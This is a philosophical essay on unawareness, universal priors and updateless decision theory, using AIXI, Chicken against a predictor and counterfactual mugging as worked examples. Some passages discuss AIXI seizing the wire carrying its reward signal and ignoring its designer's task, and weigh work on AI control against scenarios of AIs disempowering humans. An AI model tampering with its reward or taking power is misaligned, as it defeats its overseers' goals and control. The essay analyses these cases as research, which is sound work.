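According to *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), being aware of a proposition means being able to refer to it or entertain it. An agent with a universal prior can refer to any of her programs by number. She can ask how probable program 4,712 is without realizing that it describes a vengeful neighbor.

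*Dynamic Awareness* (2020) models a similar state of mind, in which someone believes that a friend is aware of something that he himself is not. The model represents that thing with a "shadow proposition", which he knows must exist in some form although he doesn't understand what it denotes. Program 4,712 is like a shadow proposition with an exact probability attached. If awareness means entertaining the proposition that the neighbor is vengeful, the agent isn't aware of it yet.

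Romanovskiy distinguishes being able to entertain a possibility, consciously attending to it, and having considered it in the reasoning at hand, and he prefers to define awareness as the last of these. For example, he had lived in the United Kingdom for almost a decade before he realized that parents there can freely choose their children's middle names, though he presumably already had every concept he needed for this thought. He also doubts that physicists were unable to entertain the possibility of X-rays before their discovery. The ideal agent's calculation includes every program, but it is unclear whether she has thereby considered the proposition that some of them express, and so whether she is aware of it on his definition.

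A definition of unawareness in terms of attention is even harder to apply. A person attends to a few possibilities at the expense of others, while the sum over programs includes all of them without singling any out.

*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness* (2016) distinguishes between attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. Fagin and Halpern, whose model attaches a list of sentences to each state, allowed awareness to be interpreted as the ability to process, so that an agent is aware of a formula if she can compute, within a limit on time or memory, whether it is true in a given situation. On this reading, Rice's theorem makes unawareness unavoidable for any computable agent, because no algorithm can determine for every program whether its neighbor is vengeful.

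An agent can also fail to work out the implications of things she has already conceived of. The forum post *Unawareness as a computational constraint* describes someone who knows that people who stop eating beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie of food. He then hears the argument that campaigns against beef therefore increase the number of days animals spend on such farms. He has received no new evidence, so an ideal Bayesian, whose beliefs already include all their implications, would have nothing to update on. Yet people do change their minds in such cases. A bounded agent might need such an argument even if someone handed her the right program labeled "vengeful neighbor", because she would still have to work out what she would lose by refusing.

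Another approach describes an agent partly by her dispositions towards propositions she is unaware of, such as how probable she would find one if it occurred to her. A universal prior works well as a description of such dispositions. The tenant who hasn't thought that her landlord might sell could be disposed to give a sale a probability of 10 percent if somebody mentioned it. She would then already have something like a weight for the sale while still unaware of it, which premise 3 rules out.

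de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, is more favorable to the completeness claim. It is widely believed that orthodox Bayesianism can't accommodate awareness growth without catch-all propositions, which many philosophers consider defective. She rejects the argument for this and holds that the orthodox theory suits awareness growth particularly well. On what she calls the refinement view, awareness growth consists in an increase in the agent's capacity of discernment. We could then describe the tenant as someone whose possibilities covered a sale all along, although she couldn't tell it apart from the rest. Steele and Stefánsson treat the same case as the addition of a new possibility.

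The refinement view seems to give the ideal agent almost complete awareness, because her events already separate any two streams of symbols. But no set of streams separates the hypothesis about a neighbor with a grudge from the one about a neighbor with a diary, since both predict the same streams. If she came to understand the difference, she would discern more, but her predictions would stay the same.

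### An agent who needs no labels

A defender of premise 3 can reply that labels are for talking to other people, and that it matters only whether the agent's predictions and choices respond correctly to the possibility. The decision test supports this, since it requires only that she can factor the possibility into her choice. Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that we can understand the limits of an agent's beliefs apart from some role those beliefs play.

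Suppose the woman has a universal prior over neighbors who react to what she does, and the programs in which he is vengeful have a total probability of 20 percent. Ten weeks of gardening remain. Refusing to help this week would save her 2 units of effort. A vengeful neighbor would then withhold help worth 3 units in each of the other nine weeks, while any other neighbor would carry on as before. Her expected loss from refusing is 20 percent of 27 units, or 5.4, which is more than the 2 she would save, so she helps. She doesn't have to pick out the vengeful programs, because she adds up the results of each choice over all programs, including those.

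If she saw him cut off his brother after one quarrel, she would give more weight to the programs that predicted this. If the help were worth more, she would be even less willing to refuse. Someone who had never conceived that he might be vengeful would refuse and save the 2 units.

This also answers the doubt about whether the chess player with a universal prior over game records must recognize the programs that express en passant before she can use them to choose a pawn move. If she is an ideal agent, she can add up her chances of winning after each move without knowing why some moves turn out badly. I think the defence succeeds here. An ideal agent takes account of every computable possibility that affects her observations and rewards, as long as she only has to choose among actions she already has.

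It is less convincing when she has to name the possibility. Suppose a mediator asks the woman whether her neighbor is vengeful. If he defines "vengeful" as a set of records or programs, she can add up their probabilities and answer 20 percent, but then he has supplied the concept.

A defender could say that she doesn't need his definition. If her observations include years of village conversation, her mixture will predict how such questions are usually answered, and she can give that answer. But suppose the villagers are polite and always say that everyone is kind. She would then say "He's a kind man" while still acting on a 20 percent chance that he will never forgive her. Her answer would match what a villager would say without reporting her own probability.

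The defender's best response is that a good program for predicting polite villagers probably represents what they think of each other as well as what they say. That is plausible, and part of such a program might correspond closely to "he is vengeful". But to answer the mediator truthfully, she would still have to find that part and know what it stands for, which is the original problem.

People also act on possibilities they can't name. A card player may fold because something in her opponent's manner has usually meant a strong hand, though she couldn't say what. We might say that she is aware of his strong hand, but not that she has conceived of the sign that reveals it. Steele and Stefánsson accept that people with other projects may define awareness differently, and explaining oneself to a mediator is a different project from choosing whether to help.

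The lack of labels also affects a bounded agent's choices. Her approximation may leave out every program with a vengeful neighbor. If a friend then says "Perhaps he's vengeful", she has to turn that sentence into a program before she can give it any weight. If she can't recognize which program fits the sentence, she can't use the suggestion, even though the universal prior fixes the weight that the program should get.

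### When the truth is missing from the list

Learning theorists call a problem non-realizable for an agent when the truth lies outside her class of hypotheses. Non-realizability is easy to confuse with unawareness, and the two often occur together. For example, the gambler's coin alternated between heads and tails, a possibility that had never occurred to the gambler, who considered only a fair coin and a two-headed coin.

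But non-realizability and unawareness can each occur without the other. A navigator may do all her calculations as if the earth were a perfect sphere, knowing that it is slightly flattened. Her hypotheses leave out the truth, but she is aware of it. The tenant was unaware that her landlord might sell. If he never does, the possibility she missed was false, and her list included what actually happens. Her case is then not one of non-realizability, which requires the truth to be missing.

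A universal prior removes non-realizability for every computable source, but not for uncomputable ones such as the alien's halting oracle. CronoDAS, a reader of the Yudkowsky dialogue, called this a blind spot of Solomonoff induction. A person who hears about the box and wonders whether it works is aware of a possibility that the ideal agent's hypothesis class leaves out. Another reader, drocta, asked whether infra-Bayesianism, an approach to hypothesis classes that don't contain the exact truth, could handle such worlds. Even if it could, its guarantees would concern how well the agent does, and the agent might do well without understanding what the box is.

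The same confusion came up in the comments on DiGiovanni's (2025) post *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, about whether people who care about all the consequences of their actions, however distant, can compare those actions. One reader commented that unawareness seemed to belong with non-realizability and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign definite probabilities. Someone replied that it is a separate problem, because we are unaware, or only coarsely aware, of many hypotheses that are not self-referential.

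This reply assumes that non-realizability comes from self-reference, as when an agent is part of the world she is modeling and can't hold a complete model of it. That is one cause, but the gambler's hypothesis class also left out the truth, and her coin involved no self-reference. I agree with the reply's conclusion, though the case of the tenant whose landlord never sells is a better reason for it.

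In that exchange, coarse awareness means having thought of a possibility without much detail. Most people who suspect a neighbor of being vengeful have only this kind of awareness, since they couldn't say what he would do in the seventh week. The ideal agent can give a probability for every possible record of the seventh week, but may not know which of those records would show that the neighbor is vengeful.

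## New actions, outcomes and values under a complete predictive prior

An ideal agent can guard against a vengeful neighbor without having a word for him, as long as she chooses among actions she already has and cares only about her observations and rewards. Many decisions don't meet these conditions. Someone can predict well and still overlook an action she could take, or a difference between two outcomes that ought to matter to her.

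### What AIXI takes as given

In its simplest version AIXI, Hutter's reward-maximizing agent, makes m choices in all, and at step t it picks the action

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\big(r_t+\dots+r_m\big)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\dots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-|q|}$$

where a, o and r are the action, observation and reward at each step. The last sum is the universal prior. It adds up the weights of all programs q that respond to the actions with exactly these observations and rewards. The rest of the formula works backward from the final step, averaging over what AIXI might observe and taking the best action at each point.

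Suppose one step is left and AIXI must pull one of two levers, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The programs that fit its past have a total weight of 8/64. Those that give a reward of 1 for the left lever have a total weight of 3/64, and those that give 1 for the right lever have 6/64. Dividing by 8/64 gives an expected reward of 0.375 for the left lever and 0.75 for the right, so AIXI pulls the right lever.

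Observations change only which programs in the formula still fit. The designer has to choose the possible actions and observations and the range of rewards beforehand, because a program can't respond to an action that has no symbol. The prior is complete only relative to these choices.

### An action nobody had thought of

Steele and Stefánsson's conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth against an invasive cactus or have workers dig the cactus up by hand. She thinks the moth has a 60 percent chance of eating the cactus in a drought and a 90 percent chance otherwise. A drought is as likely as not, so the overall chance is 75 percent. She hasn't thought of spraying the cactus with a targeted chemical. The values in the table are made up.

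| Option | Moth would eat the cactus (75%) | Moth wouldn't (25%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Dig by hand | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Spray (not on her list) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

She releases the moth. If she knew what the moth would eat, she would release it in the good case and dig in the bad one, for an average of 8.5. Spraying is worth 9, so she would gain more from thinking of spraying than from knowing what the moth would eat.

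Steele and Stefánsson don't examine whether unawareness of options needs special treatment, though they think it plausible that their model can accommodate it. A universal prior doesn't help if the only actions an agent is aware of are "release" and "dig". The programs in the mixture predict only what would happen after those two actions, not what would happen if she sprayed.

The usual reply is that nobody needs to list options one by one, because long strings of simple actions already encode them. Suppose the agent types messages using a set of 64 characters. Its options then include anything a message could set in motion. An order to a spraying company, for example, might take 200 characters, or 1,200 bits. The ideal agent evaluates all 2¹²⁰⁰ messages of that length, including this one, and sends the order if the programs that fit its observations predict a good enough result.

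This reply works for an ideal agent whose actions include typing. The designer must have supplied a keyboard, since an agent with only two buttons has no way to place the order. The agent must also be able to evaluate every string, and there are 2¹²⁰⁰, or about 10³⁶¹, of them. The conservationist was always physically able to write the order. Any plan a person could ever carry out is a series of movements she can already make, but this doesn't show that she has thought of the plan.

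### The boundary between agent and world

AIXI's formula separates the agent from its environment, so some ordinary events have no natural place in it. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Rob B calls this separation Cartesian, after Descartes's division of mind from body, and argues that Solomonoff induction needs a more naturalistic replacement. The post, a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI named Xia, discusses AIXI's immortalism, preference solipsism and lack of interest in improving itself as signs of the problem.

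Immortalism is the assumption that observations never stop. In a well-known illustration, a robot that runs AIXI and earns rewards for scientific exploration drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. A defender can answer that AIXI doesn't need a concept of death, because a world in which the camera shows black forever and the reward stays at zero is computable and so has positive weight.

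But the weight may be too small to matter. Suppose two programs fit everything the robot has seen. In one, a falling anvil destroys the robot, and the reward is zero from then on. In the other, the robot keeps receiving an average reward of 0.5 per step after the anvil falls. If the deadly program is 10 bits longer, the robot gives it a probability of 1 in 1,025. With 100 steps left, the robot expects to lose only about 0.05 by dropping the anvil, so it will drop it for any experiment worth more than that. Seeing anvils destroy other robots would help, much as people learn about their own mortality from the deaths of others, because a program that treats all robots alike might then be the shorter one.

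Preference solipsism means that AIXI values only its reward signal. If it can reach the wire that carries the signal, it has a strong reason to seize the wire and ignore the task. This isn't a mistake by AIXI's own standard, because its formula has no term for what the designer cared about outside the signal.

The third sign is that the later maximization steps in the formula assume the agent will keep choosing by the same method. A defender can account for damage, because if a blow crosses the robot's wires so that its left arm moves when it signals the right, the result is another computable environment. Improvement is harder to account for, because although AIXI itself would not benefit from a faster processor, a computable imitation would, and a plan that assumes the imitation will always reason as it does now omits this benefit.

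One response is to have agents predict their own actions along with everything else, as Meulemans and colleagues do. Another is infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021. In episode 14 of the AI risk podcast AXRP (2022), Kosoy discusses it as an approach to naturalized induction, the problem of how a reasoner should form hypotheses about a physical world that contains her. Such a reasoner needs hypotheses about which physical process is doing her thinking, as well as about what she will see next.

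Even within the usual boundary, the designer has to decide what value to assign when observations end. In AIXI's formula, a program that gets stuck adds nothing to the sum, as if its reward were zero. If rewards run from 0 to 1, that is the worst possible result. If we subtract 1 from every reward, so that they run from −1 to 0, getting stuck becomes as good as the best possible result, even though the universal prior is unchanged.

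In 2025 Wyeth and Hutter studied a version of AIXI that assigns utilities to whole histories instead of adding up rewards. The universal prior loses some probability when programs get stuck, and this lost probability can be treated as the chance of death, with the broken-off history given its own utility. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to treat it as complete ignorance about what comes next, and to calculate expected utility with a method for incomplete probabilities that in effect assumes the worst continuation. Suppose 34 percent of the probability goes to a continuation with utility 10 and 66 percent is lost. If death has utility 5, the expected utility is 6.7. If the lost probability is treated as ignorance and the worst continuation has utility 2, the expected utility is 4.7.

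### An outcome described too coarsely

Steele and Stefánsson's tenant, who thinks a higher rent is 60 percent likely, wants to know whether she will make ends meet. Suppose she expects to have $300 left each month if she buys, and then hears that interest rates may rise. These figures are also invented.

| Option | Rent goes up (60%) | Rent doesn't (40%) | Expected amount left |
|---|---|---|---|
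| Keep renting | $100 | $400 | $220 |
| Buy, and interest rates stay the same | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Buy, and interest rates go up | −$200 | −$200 | −$200 |

Before she hears about the rates, she buys. Afterward, buying is better only if the chance of a rise is below 16 percent. She had never separated the two cases, so her original figure of $300 wasn't an average over them.

A universal prior would solve this problem for her if she cares only about her bank balance and her observations include her bank statements. Every program would then predict the balance in full detail, so she would never have to value a vague outcome. The problem remains for someone who cares about things she will never observe.

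In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) considers people who give weight to everyone their actions might affect, however distant. They can describe the far future only in broad categories, each covering a huge number of possible worlds, and they haven't thought of some categories at all. DiGiovanni's measure, unawareness-inclusive expected value, takes both problems into account.

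1. List the hypotheses you are aware of, and add a catch-all.
2. For each hypothesis, write down several more specific versions, as rough stand-ins for worlds you can't describe fully.
3. Give each version a value. Instead of one probability distribution over the versions, keep a set of distributions, because nothing justifies choosing exactly one.
4. Calculate each option's expected value under every distribution in the set. One option is better than another only if it comes out ahead under all of them.

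DiGiovanni applies the model to the choice of whether to work on AI control, which here means research to stop AI systems from taking power from people. This work changes the probabilities of four hypotheses about who shapes the long-term future, but not how good each future would be. DiGiovanni admits that the numbers are guesses, but argues that nobody has grounds for more precise ones. The table gives one of his comparisons, in which a single value changes.

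| Who shapes the future | Change in probability | Value (A) | Contribution (A) | Value (B) | Contribution (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs that have disempowered humans | −2.0 points | 0.7 | −0.0140 | 0.7 | −0.0140 |
| Relatively benevolent humans | +1.0 point | 2.0 | +0.0200 | 0.2 | +0.0020 |
| Relatively malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.0002 | −0.2 | −0.0002 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
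| Total | 0 | | **+0.0058** | | **−0.0122** |

The work is worth doing under A and harmful under B. It becomes harmful when the value of a future under benevolent humans falls below 1.42, and DiGiovanni's range for that value is 0.2 to 2. He allows figures as low as 0.2 because benevolent humans might, for example, think less carefully than AIs would before permanently fixing their values. In another of his comparisons, the values stay the same but the work raises the chance of an AI takeover by half a percentage point instead of lowering it by that amount, perhaps because it makes companies complacent. The total then falls from +0.0005 to −0.0045. He concludes that neither option is better.

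Suppose there are only two distributions to consider. Plan A is 1 better than doing nothing under both, while plan B is 5 worse under one and 5 better under the other. Oddly, the rule excludes doing nothing, because A is better, but gives no reason to prefer A to B, even though B may do harm.

Thinking of more hypotheses doesn't reliably narrow the set. If someone thinks of a new way her plan could backfire, she has to decide whether the catch-all probably contains more of them, which depends on how she came to think of this one. DiGiovanni suggests that a bias toward action brings to mind reasons to act, and that some kinds of risk aversion bring to mind reasons not to. People also tend to think of hypotheses they find interesting. It is hard to say how much to correct for these tendencies, or in which direction.

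A defender of universal priors could object that an ideal agent would have a single distribution and so single expected values, but the signs of those values can depend on the choice of universal machine. Suppose the hypothesis about benevolent humans has only the two versions in the table, worth 2.0 and 0.2. The work is worth +0.0022 if the better version's program is two bits shorter, which gives that version 80 percent of the weight, and −0.0086 if it is two bits longer, which gives it 20 percent. A change of universal machine that shifts the relative lengths from one case to the other, a difference of four bits, therefore reverses the sign of the work's value. An agent predicting a stream of symbols can usually wait for evidence to correct such differences, but evidence about how the far future turns out won't arrive before the decision.

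*Unawareness as a computational constraint* defends precise probabilities in another way. If unawareness is only a shortage of computing power, the remaining uncertainty is about the verdict an idealized version of oneself would reach. The post assumes that a rational agent can't predict which way further reflection will move her estimate of this verdict. Her current estimate must therefore be the average of the estimates she might reach later, as the conservationist's 75 percent is the average of 60 and 90. But this only works if the agent has a definite estimate to begin with, and DiGiovanni denies that anyone has grounds for one in these cases.

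DiGiovanni's conclusion concerns only the reasons that come from impartial altruism. *Cluelessness*, a summary of his argument, denies that the conclusion implies that nothing we do matters. A tenant who cares about her own budget, or a parent who cares about her child, still has reasons to act.

### A distinction that changes what matters

A cook boils lobsters alive because they taste slightly better that way and she doesn't have to kill them first. One day a guest asks whether it hurts them. She had never considered this, and she finds that she cares a great deal whether it does.

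| Option | Boiling doesn't hurt | Boiling hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Boil the lobster alive | 10 | −10 |
| Kill it first with a knife | 9 | 9 |

She used to compare 10 with 9, so she boiled the lobster alive. Now she should boil it alive only if the chance that this hurts it is below 5 percent.

Suppose the cook had a universal prior over everything she sees, hears and tastes. Two programs could make the same predictions about every dinner but differ on whether the lobster feels anything, just as the grudge and diary programs differed about the neighbor. Her predictions could be perfect before the guest spoke and unchanged afterward. If her reward depends only on taste and effort, as a designer could arrange for AIXI, whether the lobster feels anything also makes no difference to what she does.

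Someone might describe this as ordinary awareness growth about facts, in which the cook always cared about pain but hadn't noticed that it was at stake. This fits Steele and Stefánsson's approach, which takes an agent's basic values as given, and it is a natural description if she already avoided hurting dogs and birds. It is less natural if she had never been concerned about animals, because then she had no settled view about how much pain to accept for a better dinner, and the guest's question led her to form one.

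In 2011 de Blanc called a related problem an "ontological crisis". An agent may define her goal in terms of the things in her model of the world. If she replaces the model with a better one, the goal may no longer have a clear meaning, and she can't plan until she has given it one. For example, a doctor in 1940 might have wanted to keep her patients alive, and counted anyone with a heartbeat as alive. Later, ventilators could keep a heart beating after the brain had died. The doctor's old goal doesn't settle whether these patients are alive, and neither does a more accurate forecast of their pulse.

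De Blanc proposed translating the goal by finding the map between the old and new models that best preserves how things change in response to the agent's actions. In the doctor's case, the new patients resemble the living ones in having a pulse and the dead ones in never waking up. Which match is better depends on how much each resemblance counts, which is close to the question she was trying to answer.

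A defender of the completeness claim could replace the reward signal with a utility function over programs. This function would assign a number to every program together with everything that happens when the program runs, so it would already cover the lobsters and the ventilators. The agent could then evaluate any outcome she encountered, just as a universal prior gives some weight to every computable hypothesis.

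This assumes that someone has already decided how much every possible world is worth, including worlds nobody has imagined. To write down a function that assigns these values, she would have to recognize which programs contain pain and decide how bad each kind of pain is compared with everything else. A short rule, such as counting the 1s in a program's output, would assign values without this work, but there is no reason to think she would agree with them.

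The comparison with the prior also fails because dominance makes a poor choice of prior tolerable by limiting the total log loss. No similar limit applies to a poor choice of utility function. If boiling does hurt lobsters and the cook's utility function ignores this, she loses 19 units of utility with every lobster she boils, or 1,900 after a hundred, and none of the dinners gives her a reason to change the function.

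She could instead be uncertain about her own values and give some weight to every computable utility function. Evidence can shift these weights only if the functions come with different predictions about something she can observe, such as what she would say about lobsters after long reflection. The universal prior doesn't link what is valuable to what she will observe, so she would have to choose that link herself.

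## Choosing a whole policy in advance from a universal prior

An agent who has settled what she can do and what she values still has to choose whether to act on her current probabilities or her initial ones. An updateless agent keeps to the policy that had the highest expected value under her prior. A universal prior seems well suited to her, because if it left out no possibility when she chose, she should never discover one that would have changed her choice.

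Being updateless makes no difference in most decisions. A policy is a list of instructions, one for each thing the agent might observe, so it can include "treat the patient if the test is positive". A doctor who adopts that instruction before the test treats the same patients as one who waits for the result and conditionalizes on it. The two approaches can differ if what the agent would do after one observation affects what happens elsewhere, for instance because somebody can predict her.

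### Why a predictor gives her a reason to commit

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (drive on). In Macé and colleagues' version, Alice's opponent perfectly predicts how she will respond, then moves first. Alice loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she swerves after he dares, and nothing if she dares after he swerves.

If Alice decides only after her opponent has moved, she will swerve whenever he dares, because swerving loses her 1 and crashing loses her 10. He foresees this, so he dares, and she loses 1. If she instead chooses in advance a policy of daring whenever he dares, he foresees a crash and swerves. She then loses nothing and never has to carry out the threat.

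The policy is dangerous if the predictor may dare no matter what Alice does. Macé and colleagues call such a predictor crazy and write p(C) for the prior probability that Alice faces one.

| Alice's policy if he dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare back | 0 (he swerves) | −10 | −10p(C) |
| Swerve | −1 (he dares) | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is better only if p(C) is above 1/10. If p(C) is 1/20, daring back is worth −0.5, so an updateless Alice adopts that policy. If the predictor dares anyway, she can infer that he is crazy, since a normal one would have swerved. She still drives on and crashes, because she judges the policy by her prior, which gives a 19/20 chance that the policy makes him swerve.

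### Thinking of the crazy predictor too late

Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She is certain her policy will make the predictor swerve. When he dares instead, it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy. Macé and colleagues consider several ways for her to respond.

If she is closed-minded, she ignores the new thought, keeps to her plan and crashes. Ignoring it is at least consistent, but it doesn't always tell her what to do, because she might have discovered a rule that forbids the move she had planned.

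If she is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had at the start, given everything she can now conceive of. She then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those still open to her. If she thinks she should have given the two types of predictor equal probabilities, daring back had an expected value of −5, so she swerves.

A normal predictor can take advantage of this. He dares so that she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, and she loses 1 where a closed-minded Alice would have lost nothing. She could instead be open-minded except when that would let someone exploit her, but in this game she would dare back even if she thought crazy predictors were common. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be both optimal by her revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They prefer optimality.

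Some readers of their proposal objected that agents would still race, but now to adopt strange threats early so that others would think of them, revise their priors and give in. One reply is that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them the same prior, she would have swerved anyway, so discovering them late leaves her no worse off than full awareness would have.

### Three agents who see the predictor dare

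If a universal prior already contained the crazy predictor, Alice would apparently have nothing to revise. Macé and colleagues don't examine this case. The comparison below extends their example, keeping their payoffs and giving the crazy predictor an invented weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

| Version of Alice | If he dares | Result against a normal predictor | Result against a crazy predictor |
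|---|---|---|---|
| Never conceived of a crazy predictor, keeps her policy | She dares | 0 | −10 |
| Gives him a weight of 2⁻²⁰, keeps her policy | She dares | 0 | −10 |
| Gives him a weight of 2⁻²⁰, conditionalizes and chooses again | She swerves | −1 | −1 |

The second Alice chose her policy by comparing −10 × 2⁻²⁰, or about −0.00001, with −1. Although the right hypothesis is on her list, she crashes just as the first Alice does, so she is de facto unaware of it. The convergence theorems don't help her, because she never acts on her updated probabilities.

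The third Alice swerves because that is the better reply to either type of opponent once he has dared. She can't tell from his daring which type he is, because a normal predictor foresees that she will swerve and so dares too. Her probability for the crazy type therefore stays at 2⁻²⁰. By her own prior, conditionalizing leaves her 9 better off in about one game in a million and 1 worse off in all the others.

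If the loss from a crash were more than about 1.05 million instead of 10, the second Alice would adopt the policy of swerving and the first would not.

Evidence from outside the game can also lead the two Alices to different policies. Suppose Alice can look up how the predictor has played against other drivers, half of whom were the kind who swerve. A normal predictor will have dared about half the time and a crazy one every time, so each dare on the record doubles the odds that he is crazy. After 17 dares and no swerves, the probability that he is crazy has risen from 2⁻²⁰ to 1/9, above the 1/10 threshold for swerving. An updateless Alice can work this out before she sees the record, so her best policy includes an instruction to swerve if the record shows at least 17 dares and no swerves. The Alice who never conceived of crazy predictors has no reason to include that instruction.

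The instruction fails if a normal predictor can foresee it and build up such a record at little loss to himself. He would dare 17 times so that he looked crazy. Alice could then no longer use the record to tell the two types apart, and she would do better to ignore it. An updateless agent therefore gets a universal prior's long-run guarantees only when neither the evidence nor her results in other situations depend on how she would respond to that evidence.

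The weight of 2⁻²⁰ may be far too low for the crazy predictor, because "always dare" is a very short program and a program that predicts Alice and responds to the prediction is probably longer. A simplicity prior might therefore favor the crazy predictor, and Alice would swerve from the start. AIXI's formula also can't properly represent the normal predictor, because its programs respond only to actions the agent has already taken. A predictor who moves first would make the same move under every policy Alice considered, so the formula gives her no reason to commit. To represent him properly, she would need hypotheses that take her whole policy as input.

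Low weights are more plausible for opponents with unfamiliar ideas about fairness. Macé and colleagues mention such ideas as something an early AI system might fail to conceive of. Someone who rejects every bargain that violates the fishing village's rule for dividing the catch can be as stubborn as a crazy predictor. If the prior is defined on a machine without the villagers' background knowledge, his initial weight might be far below 2⁻²⁰.

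### Worlds that reward a different policy

An updateless agent can also have trouble because her prior includes too much. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski (2024), argues this about updateless decision theory (UDT), the best-known theory of this kind.

He starts with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people accurately, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100.

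In Demski's version, Omega returns every week with the same offer, based on the same toss. The calculation hasn't changed, so the agent pays every week forever. After 100 weeks she has paid $10,000 for the sake of a result that never occurred. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by then, though some replied that they would happily go on paying.

Demski's more general argument is about how the agent could know that she is playing this game. In textbook problems, her prior matches the problem's description. A real agent would have to learn from experience what situation she is in, which requires a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, that gives some weight to many strange worlds. He imagines one of them, Lizard World, where lizards richly reward anyone whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. If Lizard World has enough prior weight, an updateless agent on Earth will refuse Omega in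 order to earn a reward in a world she isn't in.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lizards' reward is worth $1 million and the agent values every dollar equally. Refusing Omega is then the better policy if the prior probability of Lizard World is above about 0.5 percent. An agent who conditionalized on fifty years of evidence that she lives on Earth would have almost stopped believing in Lizard World, but an updateless agent with the same evidence still uses the prior probability.

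The agent with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior never collects the evidence against its imaginary hell, whereas the agent who obeys the lizards has the relevant evidence but doesn't use it.

One reader replied that every Bayesian theory has this problem. An agent who conditionalizes might be confident that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward her after death for not eating apples, and so avoid apples all her life. If reasonable priors make such a god improbable, they should also make the lizards improbable.

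Demski accepts the comparison but thinks updateless agents are worse off. If an agent conditionalizes, evidence can count against the god, and a simplicity prior gives the god little weight if he takes many bits to describe. For an updateless agent, only the starting weight matters. The lizards may also be fairly simple to describe, since they could reward the same behavior in every world and their description wouldn't need to single out Earth. Demski adds that if utility is bounded, a reward spread over many worlds might leave little for behavior on Earth.

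The god in the reader's example leaves no evidence before death, so conditionalizing on a lifetime of observations wouldn't help with him either. Demski's argument is stronger for worlds that the agent's observations rule out, as life on Earth rules out Lizard World. The reply about reasonable priors is right, but it leaves the universal prior unable to settle the matter, because somebody would have to decide which worlds are reasonable before the agent chose her policy.

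Another reader pointed out that a broad prior also includes worlds that reward the opposite behavior, so the rewards might cancel. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, though he doubts everything cancels. Under a universal prior, two such worlds with equal rewards cancel only if their weights are equal. If the world that rewards paying Omega needs a program three bits longer, it has an eighth of the lizard world's weight and offsets only an eighth of its reward. On a different universal machine, the lizard world could need the longer program.

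### Updating late

Demski suggests a compromise that he calls Eventual Learning. The agent chooses her policy using outdated beliefs that eventually take in every observation. If her beliefs lag 52 weeks behind, she pays Omega for the first 52 weeks, $5,200 in all, and then stops, because the beliefs she acts on then include the result of the toss. If the coin had landed heads, the same policy would have earned her $520,000. The lizards also lose their influence once the evidence about Earth is old enough to be included in her beliefs.

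Demski doesn't insist that rational agents must follow this principle, and he has an imaginary critic raise the main objection to it. At the start, the agent would expect to do better by paying forever, so she has a reason to turn herself into a fully updateless agent while she still can. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched results of that kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, which weakens this reply. However, the results hold only under certain conditions, and they don't solve the lizard problem.

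Demski also considers letting the possible worlds bargain with one another. Suppose Omega will visit five times and the agent has $500. If she pays twice, she ends with $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads. A standard bargaining rule picks the policy with the highest product of the two amounts, which is paying twice, at 6.15 million compared with 6.1 million for paying three times. Under this rule she gives up some money to help the world that didn't happen, but stops after two payments. Demski wonders whether a similar rule could justify mostly ignoring the lizards because they ask for too much. He says the idea still needs working out.

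One commenter on the essay concluded that no agent can be perfectly updateless and also learn. Learning requires the agent to stop making sacrifices for worlds that her evidence has ruled out, which a perfectly updateless agent never does.

### When revising the policy is redundant

Macé and colleagues treat the rule for setting priors as an input to their model. An open-minded agent needs a prior for every awareness state she might reach, but they don't specify what those priors should be. They mention giving equal probability to each hypothesis, or more to simple and natural ones. They offer such rules only as a possible starting point, and expect that they would often be computationally intractable.

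A universal prior is one such rule. Suppose that Alice thinks of crazy predictors for the first time, and an oracle tells her that the weight they should always have had is 2⁻²⁰. Daring back is still the better policy, so she drives on. Macé and colleagues note that open-minded and closed-minded agents follow the same policy in this game if the prior probability of a crazy predictor is low enough. An ideal Alice would not need the oracle, because her original calculation already included every crazy predictor, whether or not she could have described one. Having the idea later would give her no reason to change her policy.

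A bounded Alice can't rely on this, because her approximation may omit an opponent to whom the universal prior gives a weight of more than 1/10. Her policy would then be wrong even by the standard of the universal prior, and she could correct it only by revising her own prior. A new option, such as phoning the other driver before the game, would also require a revision, since neither her old policy nor her prior covers it.

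Even an ideal Alice may come to reject her prior. On a different universal machine, the crazy predictor's program could be 17 bits shorter relative to the normal predictor's. The crazy predictor would then have a weight of about 1/8 instead of 2⁻²⁰, and Alice would swerve. If she only had to predict, more data would make up for the 17 bits. But in Chicken she chooses her policy in advance, so seeing the predictor dare doesn't change it, and whether she crashes depends on the choice of machine.

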